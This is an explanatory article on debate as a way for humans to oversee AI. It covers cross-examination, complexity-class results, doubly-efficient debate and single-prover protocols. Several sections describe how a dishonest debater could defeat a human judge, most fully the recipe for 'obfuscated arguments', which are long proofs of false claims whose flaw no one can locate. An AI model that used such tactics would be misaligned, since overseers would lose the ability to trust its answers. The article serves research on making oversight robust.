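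The same pattern appears in any argument that rests on an ambiguous claim X and a second claim that X implies the conclusion. X is true in one sense but implies the conclusion only in another sense, in which it is false. Philosophers call a similar move the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Recursive debate makes the ambiguity easier to exploit, because the judge closely examines only one part of the argument and may never see X used in its other sense.

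The team ran into this in debates about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't raise the water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would raise the water, but its displacement doesn't increase. "Displacement" and even "weight" also had several reasonable meanings. Judges did not reliably follow when honest debaters tried to point out the switch between meanings within the character limit.

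Asking for a definition would settle the primes case, but it doesn't help when a debate depends on more unfamiliar concepts than anyone can define in the space available. Judges also can't rule against every debater who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters do too.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they would use. She dropped the idea because nobody can prepare an answer to every question a hostile opponent might ask. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what came later in the debate.

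Under the cross-examination rule, the organisers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, in a question of up to 200 characters. The opponent can question the copy around ten times and choose which reply to quote to the judge. The judge reads only the quotation, so the questioning takes up little of the judge's attention.

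The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. In the primes example, the honest debater asks it whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the honest debater challenges the sum and quotes the reply to show that the sum counts 5 twice. If it says no, the honest debater challenges the second count, since 7 is the only prime left. If the copy gives different replies, the honest debater can quote both to show the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a longer debate that begins with the claim that there are nine primes up to 20. The dishonest debater in that debate defines the range as above 5 and up to 10, and loses because it contains only one prime.

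To choose the right branch, the honest debater has to know how the copy usually answers. Barnes and colleagues assume it knows this, because the debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that two identical people working on separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not know what the other had found. In Barnes's version, the debaters also share activations, the intermediate results that a neural network computes. It remained uncertain whether this would give each debater enough insight into the other.

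A dishonest copy might also reject every definition offered. The honest debater could then rephrase the question, and eventually quote the refusals as evidence of evasion. A debater who refuses to commit to a claim should also not be able to use it later, since the opponent can show the judge the refusal. Barnes and colleagues thought some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

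Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle down. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but the opponent, which is another copy of the same model, cannot predict their answers. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium for training to settle into. If they are right, a guarantee about what happens in equilibrium would not apply.

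### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. Debate without cross-examination cannot go beyond PSPACE because the judge reads a transcript of polynomial length, and a computer with roughly that much memory can work out who would win by trying every possible debate in turn, reusing the same memory.

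Vague descriptions can make an error hard to locate. Suppose a dishonest debater makes a false claim about the final state of a computer's memory after 2ⁿ steps, and the memory is too large for the transcript to describe in full. The debater describes the memory at the halfway point, and the opponent has to say which half of the computation contains an error. The opponent can do this in the first round. The exact starting state determines the correct halfway state, the claimed final state requires a different one, and the opponent can ask about a bit on which the two differ. After another round, the debaters are arguing about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end are all described vaguely. Many readings of the middle fit the beginning and many others fit the end, but none fits both. The opponent could not find the faulty half with any polynomial number of questions.

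The opponent can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start of the debate, for any bit of the memory at any step. The question is short because, for n = 100, naming one of the 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only about 100 binary digits. If the copy answers consistently, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to a complete table of the computation, though nobody writes it down. The opponent knows the table and keeps choosing the half with the error until a single faulty step is left. That step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them. If the dishonest debater now gives a different value for one of them, the opponent quotes the copy's answer. If the copy answers at random, asking the same question several times exposes this.

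The imaginary table can include a proof as well as a computation. A debater who answers "yes" to a problem in NEXP commits to an enormous proof and every step of checking it. If the answer is yes, the debater can choose a valid proof, and the opponent will find no error. If the answer is no, any table the debater commits to must contain an error, and the opponent can steer the debate towards it. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists debate with cross-examination under NEXP, and amplification under EXP when every message in the tree is short enough for a person to read in full. In theory, then, the rule lets debate solve harder problems than that form of amplification can.

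Cross-examination does not make debate stronger than every form of amplification. Hubinger (2020) proves in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that if messages may contain pointers to texts of any length, amplification can settle every problem that a computer can decide, including all of NEXP. Like the PSPACE result, these comparisons assume a reliable judge, models as powerful as necessary, and optimal play. Under these assumptions, someone who knew the model was optimal would have reason to trust its answer even though they could not check it. One commenter replied that such results do not show that the models people actually train are safe. Another still found it useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and said he trusted learning algorithms more when someone had proved that they would succeed with unlimited data and computing power. That is a fair reason to use these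 results when choosing between protocols, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's point about safety.

The result also requires the copies to be independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify in their formal definition that the copies cannot communicate. A developer can arrange this by running several copies of a language model or, with less computation, by removing the later messages from the model's context before asking the question. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, has neither cross-examination nor counterarguments, and UK AISI asks whether an improved version could restore both.

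### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team needed a substitute for cross-examination in its own experiments. One option was backtracking, where if a debater gives an unexpected answer about what a term meant, both players return to the point where it first appeared, settle the meaning and replay the debate from there. A player who is about to lose could keep forcing replays, and in the worst case the debate would take exponentially long. The team therefore relied on good faith, which it considered acceptable because the rule was for machines and the team only needed a version that people could play.

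They also proposed, but had not tested, a game between teams of two. Each team's second member leaves the room before the debate begins. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the argument, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads the debate only as far as the disputed statement and says what it meant. Alice's partner reads everything, sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

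Readers found a counterexample to this rule too. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team whose chance of persuading the judge has fallen below 50% should always issue a challenge. One reader suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question from Alice, who would win if Bob and his partner answered differently. But they could agree to say yes to everything. The same reader also noticed that Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree.

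By the end of 2020, the team had a simpler arrangement, in which the teammate who has read only the early part of the debate answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. But a teammate is a different person and may misread the notes, so honest teammates can accidentally contradict each other, which two copies of an honest model should not do.

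## Obfuscated arguments: false proofs whose error neither debater can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a winning strategy for dishonest debaters that none of their rule changes had stopped. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a long argument in which some step is wrong, but neither side can tell which. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem. They had no fix for it and thought it might seriously limit both debate and amplification.

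The earlier repairs don't help because they depend on an honest debater who knows where to look for the error. Accepting a small penalty to choose the next claim is worthwhile only if the choice leads to the error. Cross-examination establishes what a statement meant, but an obfuscated argument can be clear and still contain a mistake that nobody can find.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano observed in their own debates that people arguing about physics in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose, and that the result looked much like honest play. They took this as a sign that dishonest debaters might have a fairly general strategy, which would be a worse problem than an occasional hard question.

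### What the judge sees

Every obfuscated argument has an honest counterpart that the judge finds very hard to distinguish from it:

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| Flawed steps | A few, enough to invalidate the whole | None, but a few would invalidate the whole |
| Size | Too large to find a flaw by checking steps at random | Too large to find a flaw that way if there were one |
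| What the critic tells the judge | There is a flaw, but I don't know where (true) | There is a flaw, but I don't know where (false) |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

In both cases the judge faces a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help, since they will probably all be correct either way.

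The honest debater could still avoid this problem by convincing the judge that if the honest argument had a flaw, anyone who looked for it would have found it. The critic's failure to produce one would then count in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater can't make this case. The claim may be untrue, or the debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know it only from having seen many similar problems, and be unable to put that experience into an argument.

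Letting the honest debater see the dishonest one's thoughts doesn't help it find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked about the different case where only the dishonest debater knows. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that developers could let one attend to the other's thoughts or context. He thinks one debater should then be unable to hide things from the other.

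### One false leaf among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. The statement A ⇒ F means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some claim A that both sides consider 50% likely, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the error is in (2), and if A is false, it is in (1). The honest debater knows this but can't do better than chance at choosing which to challenge.

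The dishonest debater then defends the challenged claim in much the same way. To defend (1), the debater picks a claim B that is 50% likely:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend (2), the debater picks a claim C that is 50% likely:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

If A, B and C are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| A | The other claim that matters | The only false leaf |
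|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |

Each further split doubles the number of leaves, but exactly one is still false. At depth d there are 2ᵈ leaves, and each has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of being the false one. At depth 10, a judge who checks ten different leaves at random out of 1,024 finds the false one with probability 10/1,024, just under 1%, and would need to check 512 for an even chance of finding it. At depth 20 there are more than a million leaves, and ten checks succeed about once in 100,000 attempts.

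A debate follows only one path, so an opponent who guesses at every fork reaches the false leaf of a ten-level tree once in 1,024 debates on average. The dishonest debater has to write only two claims per level, or twenty in all, and never needs to find out whether any of them is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later defined the problem by this imbalance, in which a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation but forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win.

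The awkward form of (1.2) keeps the number of false leaves at one, because it always splits a true claim into two true claims. A more natural defence of A, claiming B and B ⇒ A, introduces a false claim when A is true and B is false. If a debater split every claim this way, about a third of the leaves would be false, and ten random checks would almost always find a false one.

### A number that is hard to factor

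RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two very large prime factors that are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can establish that a number is composite without finding a factor, and gets the result that RSA-2048 is composite. To show that the test is reliable, the debater gives a two-step proof. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly.

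The dishonest debater picks a number X so that a factor seems about equally likely to lie on either side of it, then claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above X. At least one of these claims is false. But if the honest debater could always tell which side contained a factor, they could factor the number by halving the remaining range about a thousand times.

The honest debater can therefore say only that one of the two claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater says the same about the proof of the primality test. As each side breaks its argument into smaller steps, the debate reaches a narrow claim that its author calls certain and its critic calls very probable. A claim from the primality proof is always correct, while a claim that a small range contains no factor is correct unless that range happens to contain one of the two factors.

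Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is correct, while failing to find a factor is hardly any evidence that none exists. The judge could also learn to recognise and reject arguments like the dishonest one. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes added that the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nothing comparable for locating a factor.

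Mathematicians have sometimes believed an incorrect proof for years, so even experts who look for a mistake may miss it.

### The physics trees

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their method is a looser version of the one in formal logic:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong.
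3. Make sure that the subclaim would help your case if everyone assumed it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, then repeat the process for whatever you now have to defend.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made many false assumptions. Enough false assumptions make it easy to support a false conclusion.

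Barnes and Christiano published three dishonest trees built this way, one each about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node contains a subquestion and the dishonest answer to it, and the answers below a node are supposed to imply the answer at that node. A flaw is either a node whose answer doesn't follow from the answers below it, or an answer that is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaws except to look at every node. At the early forks, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake.

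For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest trees. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' widest disagreement at its leaves was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater at the leaves, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who was 97% sure of a true claim would find an estimate of 96% more accurate than one of 100%.

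Small doubts about single steps add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. If each of 30 steps has a 96% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is only 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore make a sound argument look unreliable without making any claim the judge could easily reject.

The other honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, because the node's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. To fix this, the honest debater would have had to restructure part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of air. So an honest tree can have weak points even when its conclusion is true.

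Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish dishonest trees from honest ones. A dishonest debater doesn't believe the answer for the reasons in the tree, but an honest debater's tree can also differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, because experts use intuitions and shortcuts that they have to justify to the judge or replace with explicit steps. Dishonest trees are also long and need nearly all their parts to be right, but the honest trees had both features too.

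The team found similar tactics in free-text debates, which have no formal structure, so the problem wasn't just a product of their rules. It was less clear how much the tactics helped there, since a dishonest debater can also win a free-text debate by evading questions or exploiting ambiguity.

### From NEXP back to MA

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected to build such debaters. They hoped a trained model would represent problems cleverly enough to navigate an argument far too large to write out in human language. It could show the judge selected parts, and the judge could trust the rest.

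They came to see this hope as too optimistic. With bounded debaters, which have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters can verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, this limits debate to problems in MA, whose proofs have polynomial length. In practice, the argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out, which rules out the exponentially large arguments that had made PSPACE and NEXP attractive.

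Longer arguments can still be trustworthy if they are robust, meaning that they fail only when many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument holds unless at least a tenth of its steps are false. If it fails, 44 random checks will find a false step with 99% probability, whether it has a thousand steps or a billion. But random checks are likely to miss the error in a large argument that is fragile, meaning that a few false steps can make it fail.

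Debate might therefore still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to understand, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. It is also unclear what debate adds in such cases, because anyone able to check enough steps to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one could have both debaters write out their entire proofs. A model trained to imitate a human checker could then search both proofs for flaws.

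Barnes and Christiano report that being limited to MA caused serious problems in their experiments with people, though they acknowledge that the complaint may sound academic. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert uses sophisticated concepts that make the reasoning compact, and may trust them from experience instead of deriving them from anything simpler. Once the expert has to spell everything out, the argument becomes long and may no longer resemble the expert's own thinking.

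A model with good concepts could be unable to justify its conclusions to the judge for two reasons. Every argument that people can follow may be so long and complicated that the model couldn't find an error in it. Or there may be an argument that matches the model's concepts closely enough for it to notice any error, but the model can't convince the judge that it would notice. Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. To supervise such decisions, developers would have to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what models learn from data without a debate.

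### The same failure in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest player, but a poor choice of subquestions can have a similar effect. In the discussion under their post, Barnes and Christiano describe the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

The factoring example shows how this could happen. A person wants to know whether a large number has any prime factors other than itself, and asks an assistant model whether there is one below X and whether there is one above X. The model can't answer, so people lower in the tree split the ranges into smaller ones until there are no levels left. If the ranges at the bottom are still too large to search but each is very unlikely to contain a factor, "no" is the model's best guess for every range, and it is almost always right. People higher in the tree combine these answers correctly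 and conclude that the number has no such factors. If it does have one, the next model learns to give a false answer.

Nobody in this tree has to be dishonest, and every person combines the replies sensibly. Someone who inspects a few questions will find correct answers, just as they would in a tree that used a good decomposition and reached the right conclusion. According to Barnes and Christiano, we can't always tell the two trees apart without unpacking them completely, which would defeat the purpose of amplification. They planned a separate post on the subject, but a reader later looked for it and couldn't find one.

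### Replies from readers

One reader summarised the finding as saying that an expert can generally construct a flawed set of arguments for a false claim such that an equally good expert can't identify the flaw and nothing immediately looks suspicious. The reader suggested that the honest debater respond by starting a debate about whether the arguments are of this kind. A respondent called this the obvious next step, but pointed out that an argument only has to look normal to the judge. The honest expert may well find it suspicious and still be unable to explain why. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach makes things messy but find this feeling hard to defend step by step.

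Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument fishy because she knows that reasoning about energy is usually simpler than the debater's method, but in a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looks like. A judge can reject suspicious kinds of argument only in subjects where they already have some sense of what is normal, and debate is supposed to help with subjects where they have none.

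Another reader proposed that both debaters first write a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, and then quote short passages from each other's text. The honest debater could look for a contradiction, or find an unsupported statement and demand the sentences that support it. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But the method takes time proportional to the length of the argument, so it covers only the problems in MA. They had originally hoped that a short debate could settle a question even when the full argument was exponentially large.

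The same limit applies to RSA-2048, where a reader asked why the judge couldn't simply verify every step of the honest debater's proof. The judge probably could if the proof were short, but not if it were too long to check in full, as the physics trees might have been.

A judge could also reject every argument that might be obfuscated. In her 2025 comments, Barnes wrote that she had never denied this would make a protocol sound. Dishonest debaters could no longer win with obfuscated arguments, but honest debaters with long, fragile arguments would lose too, so she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness. A repair would have to accept at least some of these honest arguments, such as those where the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained any flaw.

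### How little anyone has measured

Researchers treat obfuscated arguments as a central obstacle to debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained with debate is safe. This argument depends on a debate giving nearly the same answers as the much larger computation it stands in for. The paper calls obfuscated arguments the primary way this could fail, since a debate with limited computation might miss an error that examining the whole argument would expose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an opponent who can do no better than guess at random, and calls the search for a modified protocol an area of active research. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* relates the problem to doubly-efficient debate, and prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to avoid it.

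There is much less evidence that people or models can produce these arguments at will. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of such arguments and judged that a debater could get good at this with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think their work should necessarily convince others. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was that they hadn't done so systematically.

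By 2025 Barnes had become more open to the idea that the problem is rare. In her comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she found it plausible that, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised, her method for constructing obfuscated arguments doesn't work for arbitrary claims. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that a single error would have done less damage. These doubts are about how often the problem arises in practice. The logic construction still works for claims like A, B and C that neither debater can settle.

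Irving replied that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that too little empirical work had therefore examined its details. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and wanted success to mean that they reach the correct answer with very high reliability. A study that only tries to show a statistically significant improvement over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

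Jacob Pfau, another commenter, suggested a dataset for testing how often honest debaters can find arguments that small errors don't overturn. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge has to decide, without seeing the proof, whether it uses another particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a correct but unusual proof, since the judge isn't deciding whether a proof is correct. The honest debater then has to explain why the textbook's approach is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

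## Writing the whole argument out: doubly-efficient debate

An obfuscated argument works because the honest debater can't tell which branch of a large tree contains the error. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the tree with a complete written argument. One debater has to write out the argument in steps that a person could judge, and the other only has to point to a bad step. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

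The main example in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is drafting a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. The paper cites Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but wrote laws that gave him enormous power without the legislators who passed them noticing. A developer who wanted to train a model to draft laws could pay expert lawyers to check every line, but that would be very expensive for a single training example. The alternative is to set an equally skilled opponent against any drafter who might try what Moses did.

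Both debaters know the procedure to be carried out, such as a set of instructions for checking a contract. The protocol has three steps:

1. Debater A carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Where an instruction calls for human judgement, A writes what it predicts a person would say.
2. Debater B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it relies on, putting at most one question to a person. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

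If A has followed the procedure correctly, B has no wrong step to point to. If A's conclusion is false, at least one of A's steps must be wrong, and B can find it by carrying out the procedure and comparing the two records from the top. At the first difference, A's step is wrong, because all the earlier steps match. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because any record of a false result must contain a wrong step.

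For a procedure of T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than the task itself takes. The number of questions put to people stays constant as T grows. This protocol relies on cross-examination, which in their definition also lets the judge look up parts of the record without reading all of it. They also give a protocol that doesn't use cross-examination and instead repeatedly halves the computation, as in the earlier memory example. A has to describe the memory completely, so B can always choose the faulty half. The judge has to read each of these descriptions, so this second protocol works best when the procedure needs little memory.

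The protocol saves human time by having the debaters predict people's answers. During training, people answer only the disputed question. Afterwards, developers run the debate without people and trust A's output unless B objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and acknowledge that this may overestimate the debaters' power.

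### Human judgement that varies

Two careful people may disagree about whether a contract clause is fair, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which each question has some probability of a "yes". A now has to state that probability. The procedure still needs a definite answer to continue. Neither debater should be able to choose it, so they draw it at random together, using the stated probability.

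Suppose A says there is a 75% chance that a person would answer yes. A asks an independent copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks an independent copy of A for another. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the debaters add them to get 1.43 and drop the whole-number part, leaving 0.43. This is below 0.75, so A records a "yes". The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater can't influence it alone.

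B can stop the debate at any step and dispute A's probability. The judge then asks many humans that one question, and B wins if the share of yes answers is too far from A's probability. If B never objects, the last line of the record decides the debate.

Errors too small for the judge to detect could still add up. Suppose a procedure depends on the answers to 1,000 questions and accepts only if every answer is yes. If each answer is certain to be yes, it always accepts, but if each has a 99.9% chance of being yes, it accepts only 37% of the time. The theorem therefore requires a bound, K, on the procedure's sensitivity. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times that amount. With such a bound, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time when A is honest, and a false one at most 40% of the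 time when B is honest.

The number of human answers grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but it can be very large. In the published protocol it is 192d² log 100, where d is 150K rounded up. When K is 1, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. These constants are there to make the proof work, and a version that the team checked by computer in the proof language Lean has different ones. The method saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. In the procedure with 1,000 questions, K is about 1,000, so asking people every question would take less effort.

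### A literature review on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan:

- Search the literature for studies.
- Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
- Combine the results with a standard statistical model, and measure why the studies differ.

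Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement. Suppose the search finds 400 studies and the researcher wants 100 raters to judge each one, which would take 40,000 judgements without debate. In a debate, A works through all 400 studies and quotes the text that supports each decision. B objects to one exclusion, where A gave a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw. The 100 raters then judge only that study. If 74 of them see the flaw, A wins, and if only 40 do, B wins. With 4,000 studies, the debate would still need only 100 judgements, instead of 400,000.

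These numbers are much smaller than the proof requires. With 100 raters, chance alone typically moves the result by about four percentage points, so the raters would catch a badly wrong prediction but would miss many slightly wrong ones.

In another version, the researcher gives A only the question about caffeine, and A writes a plan, justifies it step by step and carries it out. B can then object to a step in the justification as well. The guarantee about the honest debater's time covers checking and carrying out the plan, but not finding it.

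### How much of a debate the judge must read

In their February 2026 paper on how many bits a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same three steps to the judge's own reasoning. Suppose a debate has ended and working out the winner would take a long calculation. Alice writes out every step of that calculation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They use this method to reach the logarithmic limit for PSPACE mentioned earlier.

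A judge can't do much better than this. With 19 reads, where each result determines where to look next, the judge can reach only about half a million places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all million bits, which takes at least 20 reads. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three reads.

The paper's theorem limits the number of reads to the logarithm of the size of the judge's calculation, plus three. If that calculation takes n² steps, the limit for a million-bit question is 43, about twice the 20 or so reads that the paper concludes are needed however hard the problem is. Even 43 is very few, but a single bit can take a person a long time to judge. A lawyer might need a day to decide whether one clause is fair. The analysis also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it leaves open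 how asking people questions would change the number of reads. Nobody has yet shown that debates between language models need as little reading as the theorem predicts.

### Why one debater was not enough

The proof of the 1992 theorem that a single prover is enough for PSPACE depends on turning logic into algebra. It replaces "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, "x and y" is 15 when x is 5 and y is 3. The judge picks numbers at random and makes the prover justify the values there. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 10 inputs, so if the judge chooses from a million values, a prover who has committed to the wrong polynomial goes undetected with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

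This can fail when one of the steps is a human judgement. A person can say whether a clause is fair, but the algebra would require an answer about a "clause" whose yes-or-no features have been replaced by numbers such as 5 and 3. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box. The 1992 theorem doesn't relativise, but the match between debate and PSPACE does, because the judge only has to evaluate the final position of a game and can ask a person an ordinary question about it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

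Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are, and one is bad. A single prover says that every clause is fine and is honest about everything else. A judge who asks people to check ten random clauses has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. These are almost the same odds as finding the false leaf in an obfuscated argument, but here a second debater can read the contract and point to the clause. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no protocol with a single prover can verify every computation of this kind while asking people far fewer questions than the computation itself requires.

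### Single provers under extra assumptions

Chen and colleagues nevertheless want to do without a second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They get around the impossibility result by restricting either the computation or the black box.

In one protocol, the computation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The prover carries out the computation, records every question with its predicted answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. It then uses a standard cryptographic protocol to prove that it has a record that matches this fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. The judge picks random entries, which the prover must reveal. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing them, so the judge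 only has to ask people whether the revealed answers are right.

If the result can change only when more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the judge checks 200 entries. A prover who has falsified that many answers escapes detection about 13% of the time, and repeating the protocol reduces this further. The number of checks is the same for ten thousand questions as for ten million. Unlike doubly-efficient debate, this protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against unlimited provers, but it needs more rounds and more work by the judge.

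They consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer isn't very meaningful. The caffeine review may be robust if no small group of studies determines its result, but the contract isn't, because one bad clause makes it unacceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the contract. If 100 people judge each clause, a prover who wants to hide the bad one has to falsify only 51 of 100,000 answers, or about 0.05%. The judge would need to check about 4,000 entries, which is more than the number of clauses in the contract. Chen and colleagues' open questions include whether there is a better way to add redundancy and which realistic tasks are robust to begin with.

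Their other protocol makes no assumption about the computation but requires the black box to behave like a low-degree polynomial. The judge then needs only one query, at a random point. The protocol suits a database, which can be converted into such a polynomial. It is harder to apply when the black box is a person, because the random point will usually not correspond to any question a person could answer.

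Later work removes the need for either assumption by having the source of each answer sign it digitally. Only the source can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes how a physician could sign each judgement about a patient's records and a laboratory could sign its test results. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) uses signed answers to construct short proofs that anyone can verify without asking the source anything, even if the result depends on a single answer. But someone still has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer. For the contract, that means 1,000 human judgements, which doubly-efficient debate avoids by letting the debaters predict them.

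Goldwasser and Kalai also turn the protocol for robust computations into one where the prover sends a single proof. The judge keeps a secret key that hides which answers will be checked, since a prover who knew this could falsify the others. Chiesa and colleagues prove that for some computations, neither a single prover nor a debate can keep the data behind a claim secret. In a simplified version of their argument, someone who wants to test whether a secret molecule binds to a target has to submit its structure.

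### The length of the written argument

Doubly-efficient debate works only if A can write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. The single-prover protocols also require the prover to carry out a computation that spells out every question for the black box. When there is a proposed solution to check, doubly-efficient debate covers the problems in MA, so it is still subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano found for bounded debaters, but it greatly reduces the number of human judgements within that limit. In their 2024 conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments as future work, so they don't present the protocol as a full solution.

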